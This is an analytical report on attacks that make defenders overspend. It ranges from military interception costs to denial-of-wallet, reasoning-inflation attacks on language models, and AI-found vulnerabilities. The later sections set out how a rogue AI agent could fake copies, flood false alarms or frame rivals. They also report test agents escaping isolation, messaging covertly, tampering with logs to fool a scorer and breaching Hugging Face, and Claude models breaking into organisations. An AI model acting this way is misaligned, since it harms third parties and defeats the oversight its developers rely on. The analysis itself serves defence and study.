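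### Making Moscow spend

Rich states also try to exhaust their opponents. In a 1972 paper for the RAND Corporation, Andrew Marshall, who later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, urged the United States to compete where it was strong and to steer Soviet spending towards things that threatened it less. In the standard example, American bombers that could fly in at low altitude forced the Soviet Union to keep buying radars, fighters and missiles to defend its very long borders. In 1986 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, made "competitive strategies" of this kind an explicit part of Pentagon planning.

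By the mid-1980s, Soviet air defence had more than 2,000 interceptor aircraft and nearly 10,000 missile launchers, and the money spent on them could not go to tanks facing West Germany. It is hard to say how much of this spending American policy caused. Moscow had started building these defences in the late 1940s, long before Marshall's paper, and the Soviet Union might have overspent on them anyway after suffering a devastating surprise invasion in 1941.

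Evidence that the policy ruined the Soviet Union is even weaker. The CIA estimated that Soviet weapons purchases grew very little from the mid-1970s and did not surge to match Reagan's build-up, and Gorbachev's government preferred cheap countermeasures to a rival shield. The policy probably influenced what the Soviet Union bought more than how much it spent. Washington spent around $30 billion on SDI in a decade. If the Soviet estimate of countermeasure costs was right, SDI cost the United States more than countering it would have cost the Soviet Union.

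### The Red Sea: the ships survived but the trade left

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023. The American navy shot down many of their drones and missiles, and reporters focused on how much more the interceptors cost than their targets. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* cites the usual example, a $2 million Standard Missile-2 fired at a $2,000 drone, and warns that such comparisons mislead.

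The navy says its ships had fired about 120 of these missiles and 80 of the larger SM-6 by January 2025. Reyes (2026) uses budget data to price an SM-6 at $4.7 million, which brings the total for both types to a little over $600 million in some fifteen months. A single destroyer costs more than $2 billion and carries about 300 people, and the Houthis didn't hit one. Many of the targets were anti-ship missiles, which cost much more than $2,000 and could have crippled a warship. The navy's spending on missiles therefore easily passes the test of value protected.

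The naval defence did not keep the sea lane busy, which was Shiffer's other measure. Most container lines sent their ships around Africa, traffic through the Suez Canal fell by more than half, and Egypt's president put the lost canal revenue for 2024 at about $7 billion. That loss alone is more than ten times what the interceptors cost. The price of a Standard Missile mattered little to shipping companies, which stayed away because the navy could not promise to stop every attack and a few hits each year were enough to deter them.

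The navy adapted by using guns where it could, and its ships' main guns fired about 160 rounds over the same period. Air force F-16s began shooting down drones with APKWS rockets. American and British forces had also been striking launch sites in Yemen since January 2024, and in March 2025 the United States began a much heavier bombing campaign, which cost more than $1 billion in its first month or so. The campaign ended in May with a truce that covered only American ships, and the Houthis attacked other ships in July.

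### Poland: fighters against decoys

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down three or four of them, while an Italian radar plane and German Patriot crews helped to track the drones. Four airports closed for some hours. Most of the drones appear to have been Gerberas, foam and plywood decoys that cost perhaps $10,000 each. If the pilots fired one missile at each of four drones, the missiles cost between $1.8 million and $4.1 million in total at American prices, depending on the type.

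In hindsight, the shots protected very little. The worst damage was to a house, and the Polish press attributed it to a stray missile from one of the F-16s. But decoys are meant to look like armed drones, and the pilots had minutes to decide. Russia said it had not aimed at targets in Poland, while the Polish government called the incursion deliberate. Many Western officials thought Russia was testing how NATO would react. If so, any waste of missiles would be a side benefit for Russia.

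The defenders could afford this exchange once, but repeating it every night would be foolish. Within two days NATO announced an operation to reinforce its eastern flank, mostly with more fighters and ships, which made routine defence more expensive. In November, Poland and Romania began deploying a cheaper defence, the Merops interceptor drone, which had already proved effective in Ukraine. Each one costs under $20,000, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

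### Iran: short of missiles, not money

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first four days Iran fired more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, mostly at American bases, Israel and the Gulf states. At $35,000 each, the drones cost about $70 million. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* estimates that the war had cost the United States $11.3 billion by its sixth day and $16.5 billion by its twelfth, though much of that paid for attacking Iran.

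An analyst quoted in Fortune (2026) thinks Iran deliberately chose a strategy of lopsided attrition, in which it expects to lose huge numbers of cheap weapons. In OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026), Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center similarly said that the price gap had let Iran raise the cost of the war. However, CSIS found that American forces rarely fired Patriots at drones, although the Gulf states may have done so early on. American forces instead used helicopters, guns and air-to-air missiles, some of which cost $1 million each.

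The Patriots were fired mainly at ballistic missiles. CSIS sees no good substitute for them in that role except other scarce interceptors, such as the longer-range THAAD. JINSA (2026), a Washington institute that favours close ties with Israel, counted that American forces fired about 1,200 Patriots and 200 THAAD interceptors in the opening campaign, or 52 percent of each stock. Replacing those Patriots at $3.9 million each would cost $4.7 billion, about 0.3 percent of the defence budget the president requested for 2027. But factories make about 650 a year and half go to allies, so the American stock would need more than three and a half years to recover.

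A simple formula shows why production barely matters during a war. If a defender has *M* interceptors, fires *k* at each of *L* incoming missiles a day and receives *p* new ones a day, its stock lasts

days = *M* / (*kL* − *p*)

JINSA's figures imply a prewar stock of about 2,300 Patriot interceptors, and American deliveries average 0.9 a day. If the defender fires two interceptors at each of 50 missiles a day, the stock lasts 23 days, and doubling production adds five hours. If the attacker's launches fall to five a day, the same stock lasts more than eight months.

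Iran's attacks fell in roughly this way. After a week it was launching 90 percent fewer ballistic missiles and 83 percent fewer drones, as American and Israeli aircraft destroyed launchers and stores. CSIS therefore judged in April, after 39 days of fighting and a ceasefire, that the United States had enough missiles for any plausible course of this war. The danger was a shortage in a later war with China. Park writes in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that "the problem today isn't money; it's time." The army has asked for 3,203 more Patriots, and the first should arrive in May 2029.

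Fighting resumed in the summer. By late July the United States had between 759 and 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its prewar stock, according to estimates in Stars and Stripes (2026), though other counts put the figure nearer half. On 25 July the *New York Times* reported that President Trump had shelved plans to escalate, partly because interceptors were running low. *The Munitions Reckoning* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relays that report, along with a warning from Dustin Walker of the American Enterprise Institute that munitions alone don't drive policy on Iran. If the shortage contributed to that decision, Iran, a much poorer country, had narrowed an American president's choices by making the United States use up its interceptors, while the United States could still easily pay for the war.

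Iran suffered heavy damage to gain that advantage. American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets there before the April ceasefire. The interceptors also mostly worked. Park reports in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that interception rates were high, and that the attacks that got through killed or injured people and badly damaged bases but did not weaken American operations.

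Some of the burden fell on other countries. JINSA estimated in the spring that Bahrain might have fired up to 87 percent of its Patriot interceptors, and Kuwait and the Emirates about 75 percent. Israel let some cluster munitions through to save its best interceptors. Ukraine, which depends on the same Patriots against Russian missiles, has to wait longer for them.

Defenders adapted quickly against drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* reports that the United States sent Merops interceptors to the Middle East and that a British Typhoon test-fired an APKWS rocket in April. The United States also built copies of the Shahed, for about $35,000 apiece, to attack Iran. Cheap weapons can run short too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) found that the army was using up Coyotes faster than suppliers could replace them. No cheap interceptor exists for ballistic missiles,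 and the best way to save Patriots was to destroy launchers on the ground. Makers of software defences face a limit other than production, because they can copy their product in seconds.

### Closing the airport

Interceptor prices have little to do with the losses at European airports, because a cheaper interceptor doesn't help if an airport closes whenever someone reports a light in the sky.

By CBO's figures, a full base defence costs about €17 million a year at the low end. German airports lost an average of about €0.5 million per relevant drone incident in 2025, so an airport would need more than 30 incidents a year to break even, assuming the equipment prevented every loss. The 25 affected airports averaged fewer than five. A simpler system that detects and jams radio signals costs about $13 million per site, or a little over €2 million a year before running costs, and could roughly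 break even at five incidents a year. That estimate is optimistic, since jamming is risky near aircraft and some drones don't use radio. The financial case for protection is much stronger at big hubs, where one closure can cost several million euros, than at small airports.

Investigators have rarely identified who caused the closures. Copenhagen airport shut for nearly four hours on 22 September 2025 after sightings of large drones. Denmark's prime minister called it the most serious attack on Danish infrastructure to date and would not rule out Russia, but in the following weeks the police named no operator and published no proof of a Russian link. Russia denied involvement.

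At Vilnius in Lithuania the objects were easier to identify. They were weather balloons that smugglers in Belarus had loaded with cigarettes. Balloons repeatedly closed the airport in October 2025, and by December the Lithuanian government had counted about 60 hours of closures that year, affecting more than 320 flights and 47,000 passengers. The smugglers expected to make a profit and the closures cost them nothing extra, so leverage can't be calculated in the usual way, by dividing the defender's costs by the attacker's.

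Lithuania called the balloon flights a hybrid attack, arguing that Belarus could stop them and chose not to. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, dismissed the complaint as exaggerated. Belarus may well have welcomed the disruption, but tolerating smugglers isn't the same as planning to drain Lithuania's economy. In late October, Lithuania responded by closing its border crossings with Belarus for about three weeks. The closure put pressure on Minsk, but it also cost Lithuanian firms that had nothing to do with the balloons and left many Lithuanian hauliers' lorries stranded in Belarus.

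### The parcels of 2024

The case against Russia is much stronger for the incendiary parcels of July 2024. *Crossing NATO Lines*, by Flis, Gielewska and colleagues, traces four bombs hidden in massage cushions and sent from Vilnius by courier. One caught fire at Leipzig airport on 20 July, shortly before it was due to be loaded onto a plane. The second burned a lorry trailer near Warsaw, the third ignited in a Birmingham warehouse, and Polish security officers intercepted the fourth. A first attempt three weeks earlier had failed because the man sent to collect the parcels got lost.

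*JIT Points to Suspected Russian Intelligence Role in Parcel Fires* (Riehle, 2026) reports that a joint team from five countries suspects Russian military intelligence, the GRU, of ordering the operation. Recruiters found people through a messaging service and often paid them in cryptocurrency. The Kremlin denies involvement. The investigators also found test parcels without explosives that the network had sent to the United States and Canada.

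Saboteurs in this network were paid between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars per job. According to Flis and colleagues, their fires at shops, warehouses and shopping centres did hundreds of millions of zlotys (at least $50 million) of damage. That is thousands of times the saboteurs' pay, and nearly all of it is direct damage. Including the GRU's spending on staff and planning would lower the ratio.

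Neither account contains evidence that the GRU wanted to make Europe overspend on security. Flis and colleagues describe the aim as sowing fear. The test parcels suggest that someone was studying air-freight routes, and Thomas Haldenwang, then head of Germany's domestic intelligence service, said that a fire in flight would have ended in disaster. A crash would have been a catastrophe whatever governments then spent. After the fires, the United States and Canada tightened screening of air freight from Europe, which was a reasonable precaution because a working bomb had already entered the system.

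## Can cheap attacks make automated defences waste money?

Software defending a computer network often responds in a fraction of a second by following a rule that someone wrote long before the attack, whereas pilots over Poland had minutes to decide whether a drone was worth a missile. If a certain signal automatically triggers spending, anyone who can fake that signal can make the defender spend money. Slower responses can be wasteful too, because people have to check reports of danger, and companies sometimes switch off their own systems as a precaution.

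### Running up the bill

Many companies rent computing power from cloud providers and pay only for what they use. Their websites often run software that automatically rents more when traffic rises, so that the sites don't crash. But this software cannot always distinguish customers from fake visitors. An attacker who sends enough fake requests can make it rent far more computing power than the customers need, and the site keeps working while the owner's bill grows.

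Researchers call this economic denial of sustainability. *Conceptualization and cases of study on cyber operations against the sustainability* (2021) traces the idea to Hoff, who described it when cloud computing was new. In a later variant, "denial of wallet", the attacker targets services that charge for each short task they run. According to *Rethinking Denial-of-Service* (2025), these attacks are becoming more common, but the industry does not yet widely recognise them. That makes total losses hard to estimate, though a single victim's loss is simple to calculate.

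Suppose a website handles a million requests a day and pays $100 for the computing. An attacker adds 50 million fake requests a day, which raises the daily bill by $5,000 to $5,100. If the attacker pays $50 a day to use a network of hijacked computers, leverage is 100. The provoked share is 100 percent because the requests break nothing. These figures are invented, and a real attacker's costs could be much higher or lower.

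### Making AI models reason for longer

AI models can also become expensive to run. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and providers usually charge for that text by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Such models waste some tokens even without an attack. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that they may produce long and repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2+3.

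*POT* (2025) measured how many extra reasoning tokens an attacker could make a model use. Its method inserts text into a question and improves that text by trial and error, without access to the model's internal workings. The researchers tested it on OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using three sets of mathematics problems. On one set, o1 used 8.3 times as many reasoning tokens, Claude 7.8 times and Gemini 6.1 times. o1 still answered 90 percent of those questions correctly, down from 95 percent, so someone who checked only the answers would probably not notice the attack.

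The study measured tokens, not money. If reasoning makes up four-fifths of the cost of an answer, 8.3 times as much reasoning makes the answer nearly seven times as expensive. The commercial models in the study are now old, and newer ones may respond differently. However, *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used a different method to lengthen reasoning three- to ninefold, so the weakness was not limited to one technique.

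The attack does harm only when someone other than the attacker pays for the answers, as when a company offers the public a free chatbot. It might also work against defensive AI services that use a reasoning model to read suspicious emails, because attackers write many of those emails. The studies did not test this, so it is an inference from laboratory results on mathematics problems.

### What a spending cap costs

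The standard remedy is a spending cap, a limit at which the service stops buying. In the website example, a cap of $500 a day would be reached after about two hours and twenty minutes, and the site would stay closed for the remaining 21.6 hours. The cap saves the owner $4,600, so it is worthwhile only if closure costs less than about $210 an hour. That would easily be true of a hobbyist's site but not of a busy shop.

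A cap also makes the site much cheaper to shut down. At the attacker's price of $1 per million requests, using up the cap costs about $5, and the attacker can then stop until the next day. *Cyber-Storms Come from Clouds* (2019) similarly points out that turning off automatic expansion converts an attack on the owner's budget into an ordinary denial of service. But a site without a cap can still go down. *DDoS Attacks in Cloud Computing* (2015) explains that expansion lasts only as long as the owner can pay and the provider has machines to spare.

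Limits on reasoning have the same drawback. If a model that screens emails reaches its limit before classifying one, its operator has to either block the email or let it through unchecked. A limit for each visitor does less harm than one limit for the whole service, but an attacker with thousands of hijacked computers can look like thousands of visitors.

### A flood of honest reports

Reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an intruder might use, take time to check even when they turn out to be false or trivial. AI tools produced a great many such reports in 2026. Most publicly disclosed flaws receive a number in a shared catalogue. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, while another count came to 97,664. The total for all of 2025 was about 48,000.

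VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Some of it arose because more organisations are now allowed to issue catalogue numbers, as noted on Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard. By VulnCheck's count, attackers had exploited about 1.4 percent of the flaws, a share that has stayed stable. It may rise for flaws disclosed this autumn, because attackers have had little time to use them. Google counts exploited flaws much more narrowly. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025.

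Anthropic's public ledger shows how far fixing software flaws has fallen behind finding them. Through Project Glasswing, the company gives selected partners access to powerful models for finding flaws. It also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers. In early November the ledger listed 4,866 flaws as reported to maintainers and another 217 as fixed, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure of 629 fixes because, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, it includes fixes from maintainers who never answered the report. Even by that count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

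Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 of these reports. By early November he had checked 34 and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Since October, curl has accepted reports of less serious flaws only in public, partly so that more people can help assess them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) shows how much more a rich company can do with its own systems. Volunteers have no comparable budget, so reports that take little effort to send can overwhelm them.

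In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic promises to help these maintainers by including a fix where possible and agreeing on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. From January 2027 it will usually publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, because other people's models are increasingly likely to find them too. It admits that the new deadlines may increase the pressure on maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher about the programme, but VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has an interest in the argument.

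The surge therefore shows a burden, but not a hostile plan. A hostile sender could impose the same burden with plausible false reports, without finding any real flaws. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, describes material such a sender could use, saying that fake AI-written attack code now commonly appears after a prominent flaw becomes public. But VulnCheck's reviewers more often reject pages because they contain no attack code at all, which looks more like carelessness than sabotage.

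### Fixing everything or fixing what attackers use

A company that tries to fix every flaw can waste a lot of money even if no attacker is trying to make it do so. Suppose its software contains 5,000 of the year's flaws and each fix costs $2,000, mostly for testing. Attackers somewhere will exploit 1.4 percent of the flaws, or 70. Each of those 70 has a 5 percent chance of causing a $2 million break-in at this company.

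The company could instead spend $20 assessing each flaw and fix only the riskiest tenth. Suppose that tenth includes 63 of the 70. Every figure in this example except the 1.4 percent is invented.

| Policy | Flaws fixed | Cost of assessing and fixing | Expected loss from break-ins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix nothing | 0 | $0 | $7.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Fix everything | 5,000 | $10.0 million | $0 | $10.0 million |
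| Fix the riskiest tenth | 500 | $1.1 million | $0.7 million | $1.8 million |

Fixing everything is an overreaction here, since it costs $10 million to prevent $7 million of expected loss. But it becomes the cheapest policy if a break-in would cost more than about $25 million, so it might make sense for a power company even though it would be foolish for a furniture shop. It would also be the best policy for the company here if AI tools cut the cost of a fix below about $180.

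Defenders can make good choices about which flaws to fix first because some warning signs are public. In June 2026 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies to set deadlines for fixing a flaw according to whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Agencies must fix a flaw with the worst combination of these within three days.

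Rushing to patch flaws can also cause harm. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, mentions US outages that appear to result partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI had found. But delay is getting riskier. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

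### Colonial Pipeline and Jaguar Land Rover

The most expensive response to a cyberattack is often to stop work. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, found a ransom note on a company computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted part of the company's business network. A little over an hour later, Colonial's own staff shut down the pipeline because they did not know whether the malicious software could spread to the pipeline's controls.

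The pipeline stayed shut for more than five days. Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered most of the coins. There is no reliable figure for the wider loss. The pipeline normally carries about 2.5 million barrels a day, so nearly 14 million barrels were delayed. If each delayed barrel cost $10, an invented figure, the stoppage would have cost about $140 million, more than thirty times the ransom. Drivers made the shortage worse by rushing to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry.

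Shutting the pipeline was reasonable given what Colonial knew that morning. At the same invented rate, a day's closure costs $25 million. If sabotage of the controls could do $1 billion of harm, a one-day closure would break even by lowering the chance of sabotage by 2.5 percentage points. A reduction that large was plausible while nobody knew how far the intruders had got, but became less plausible as investigators found no sign that they had reached the controls. Some press reports said that Colonial also feared it could not bill its customers, which would be a much weaker reason for cutting off their fuel.

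The length of the closure is harder to defend. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million for safety failings, including poor planning for a manual restart. It said this poor planning had contributed to the national disruption.

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the British carmaker, also switched off its own systems after detecting intruders around the end of August 2025. Its factories stood idle until they began a gradual restart on 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated the cost to the United Kingdom at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations. It attributed most of this to lost production at JLR and its suppliers. JLR reported £196 million of exceptional costs from the incident for the quarter, about a tenth of the national total.

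Most of the loss therefore came from the stoppage, but it is unclear how much of the stoppage JLR chose. The company called its shutdown proactive but has published little about what the intruders damaged. If they had already broken systems that the factories needed, production would have stopped anyway, and the loss would count as direct damage. Colonial's case is clearer because the pipeline's controls still worked.

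Switching off at once was probably reasonable for JLR too, since intruders left inside a connected network could have done more damage. Outsiders can't tell whether five weeks was too long. Better backups or more separate factory systems would have been worth a great deal if they had allowed an earlier restart, since the loss averaged nearly £400 million a week. A big company may be able to survive a long closure when the firms that depend on it can't. JLR's small suppliers were hurt first. Some laid off workers, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR to support its supply chain.

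Both cases show that an intruder can stop a factory or pipeline without reaching its controls, if the owner cannot quickly rule out that the intruder has reached them. Neither case is good evidence of provocation, however. DarkSide said afterwards that it wanted money, not trouble for society, and the motives of JLR's attackers have not been publicly established.

### AI makes attack and defence cheaper

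On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says attackers are combining software built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The resulting tools search quickly and exhaustively and cost little to run. Johnson describes an intruder who gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions for attacking a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

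Cheaper attacks raise leverage, but the defender loses more only if attackers use the savings to make more attempts or better ones. The NCSC's findings suggest they are making more attempts. The attackers it has described so far are people using AI as a tool, not rogue AI agents.

Network defenders also have cost advantages that an air force lacks. A Patriot missile stops at most one target, but a company that has closed a hole in its network can resist the next thousand attempts to exploit it at almost no cost. The NCSC found that these attacks used no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although the agency warns that later ones may be stealthier.

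David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Attackers' tools are also improving quickly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The NCSC responded on 1 December by advising organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Exposing less can also save money, because a system that nobody can reach from outside needs fewer urgent fixes.

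The NCSC's main complaint is that organisations have spent too little. Its *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for old weaknesses that AI can now find, and calls for urgent investment in resilience. An organisation that has put off basic maintenance for years can spend much more before overreacting becomes a concern.

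## Could a rogue AI agent gain by provoking costly responses?

A rogue AI agent would choose its own targets, unlike the AI tools that human attackers now use. A well-known argument holds that a rich and well-prepared world could contain such an agent because the defenders would have far greater resources. Those resources would help less if the agent could influence how the defenders spend them.

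### Drexler's prepared world

Drexler (2019) argues in section 32 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that hostile agents with superhuman abilities "need not threaten world stability". He thinks very capable AI services can arrive before such agents do, which would give defenders time to prepare unopposed.

He then describes four steps. First, defenders hold a design contest in which some AI systems invent attacks and others invent defences, using simulations that deliberately favour the attackers. Second, they deploy the best defences early and with plenty of resources. Third, they monitor the physical resources of potential threats. Fourth, they maintain security measures to block whatever the monitoring finds.

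Drexler adds that surveillance must establish a reliable but not "excessively conservative" upper limit on what a hostile agent could do. Security measures should be ample but no more cautious than necessary. He expects well-designed measures to be fairly mild, and warns that crude ones might require strong interventions. In effect, he assumes that the defenders will not overreact. He calls the analysis an abstract sketch that raises more questions than it can explore, so this assumption is more an open question than a mistake.

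He revisited the report after GPT-4 appeared and thought its general picture had held up, but he conceded that language models might have made general agents easier to build than he had expected. He did not return to section 32.

In *Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander likes the idea that AI services could spot rogue agents and help plan against them, but doubts that such services will come before the agents. Planning a defence against something that has rarely happened may take broad common sense, which is hard to train into a narrow service. He also expects pressure to build agents, because they would get more done. Some readers of the review told him they still thought superintelligent agents were more likely than superintelligent services. These objections concern whether the defences will exist in time, and leave open whether a rogue agent could make a prepared world waste its money.

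### Who sets the upper limit?

Suppose a rogue agent has 100 copies running and each costs $1 million to find and remove. A defender who knows how many there are needs $100 million. If the evidence is consistent with as many as 10,000 copies, a careful defender may set aside $10 billion. An agent that can cheaply leave traces of copies that don't exist can therefore make the defender set aside more money. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why Drexler's condition is hard to meet. Setting a limit that is reliable without being too cautious requires good information, and the agent has a strong incentive to corrupt that information.

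*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people who use only AIs that follow simple instructions in predictable ways might lose to a rogue AI. It also asks whether countries would have to keep racing to build stronger systems forever, in case a rogue one is hiding somewhere. If so, they could face a permanent cost even if no rogue AI exists. The essay does not calculate that cost or explain how an agent might raise it on purpose. This report infers both from the behaviour of terrorists, drone pilots and hackers, but AI agents may behave differently.

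### Four things an agent might want

The first possible aim is to drain the defender's money, as bin Laden said he was doing. This suits an AI agent less well than it suited al-Qaeda, which hoped that an expensive war would make the United States withdraw. An agent that wants to keep running gains only if the spending leaves less money for finding it, but frightened governments usually spend more on security.

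Diverting attention takes much less. If a country has 200 people who can properly investigate an AI intrusion, and each incident occupies ten of them for two weeks, twenty simultaneous incidents will occupy them all. Their pay for those two weeks might come to $2 million, a small sum for a government, but nobody would be free to investigate a twenty-first intrusion. Fear can also divert attention even if no agent does anything. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that exaggerated AI threats compete with real problems for attention and resources.

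An agent might instead use false alarms to erode defenders' trust in warnings, so that they respond too little. Suppose that checking an alarm, such as by evacuating a station after a bomb warning, is worthwhile only if more than one alarm in 100 is real. If five in every 100 are real, defenders should check them all. But if an agent adds 900 false alarms, only five in 1,000 are real, and checking them all costs twice as much as it saves. Ignoring the alarms is then cheaper, even though the danger hasn't changed. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that attackers will try something similar by making security software label legitimate files as malware. This aim conflicts with draining the defender's money, because a defender who ignores alarms stops paying to check them.

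The fourth aim is to set defenders against each other, for example by making an attack look like the work of a rival company or state. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* suggests that the United States and China could each hold a kill switch for the other's leading AI laboratories. This might reassure both governments, but a rogue agent could fake signs of an AI takeover in one country, which might lead the other to use its switch. This misuse is an inference from the essay's proposal.

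### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents acting outside their developer's control caused a large and expensive response. OpenAI was running them in a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, and OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards to see what they could do. Most of the later trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

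OpenAI had earlier warning signs. According to its technical report, agents had been leaving each other notes in an internal store of software packages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the package store. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the security holes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

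By the next day, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of its production systems and copied private code and some internal data.

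Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems, and announced it the next day.

METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored. Many had been given impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any obtained improperly. They hoped that Hugging Face held clues about the scorer. OpenAI had never set up that check, so hundreds of agents overreacted, making an enormous effort to get around a safeguard that did not exist.

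None of this looks like provocation. A group that wants a response needs someone to notice its actions, while these agents looked for ways to tamper with the records of theirs. METR found signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, always on a small scale. Wherever the agents explained the tampering, their aim was to fool the scorer, not people. The evidence is limited because the three investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The findings reveal a good deal about why these agents attacked, but little about what similar agents might do with a different goal.

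### What the response cost

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. The company also brought in outside specialists and told the police. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which relays an industry postmortem, reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

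Part of that rebuilding was due to confusion. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across Hugging Face's systems, and it closely resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's access. Staff rebuilt every system where they could not tell the difference. Leaving the code behind took the agents almost no effort. This is the incident's best evidence that an agent could raise a defender's costs by creating doubt, although here it seems to have happened by accident. Victims also lack the attacker's records, and eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* points out that they may have to rebuild systems before the AI company gives them a full account.

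Hugging Face's disclosure does not state the cost of any of this. The company's chief executive called on OpenAI to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, but that figure was a demand, not an estimate of the damage.

Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that OpenAI's investigation used 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by the chips that run AI models). Three infrastructure experts valued that at between $4 million and $15 million, probably around $7 million. OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget, in which case the investigation delayed research instead of increasing spending.

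Other costs were probably larger. By late July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also put a two-week pause on some training of models meant for release and kept its largest planned run for such models on hold. New monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

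Not all of this should be attributed to the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also decided that Astra, a different unreleased model, posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and its own rules required a pause for such a risk. OpenAI paid for both the agents' computing and the investigation, so leverage can't be calculated in the usual way.

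The investigation was probably worth the money, since it found that the agents had also breached four other services. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue was the clearer mistake, because stopping one evaluation would have cost very little and might have prevented everything that followed. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

The cost also fell unevenly among companies. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". An agent that could choose which company to embarrass might therefore help that company's rivals, even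 if the total cost was small.

### Claude's break-ins

News of the OpenAI incident led Anthropic to check its own tests, even though the agents involved had never attacked Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw signs of trouble. It later found a fourth incident and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which Claude then reviewed. That search found nothing else as serious.

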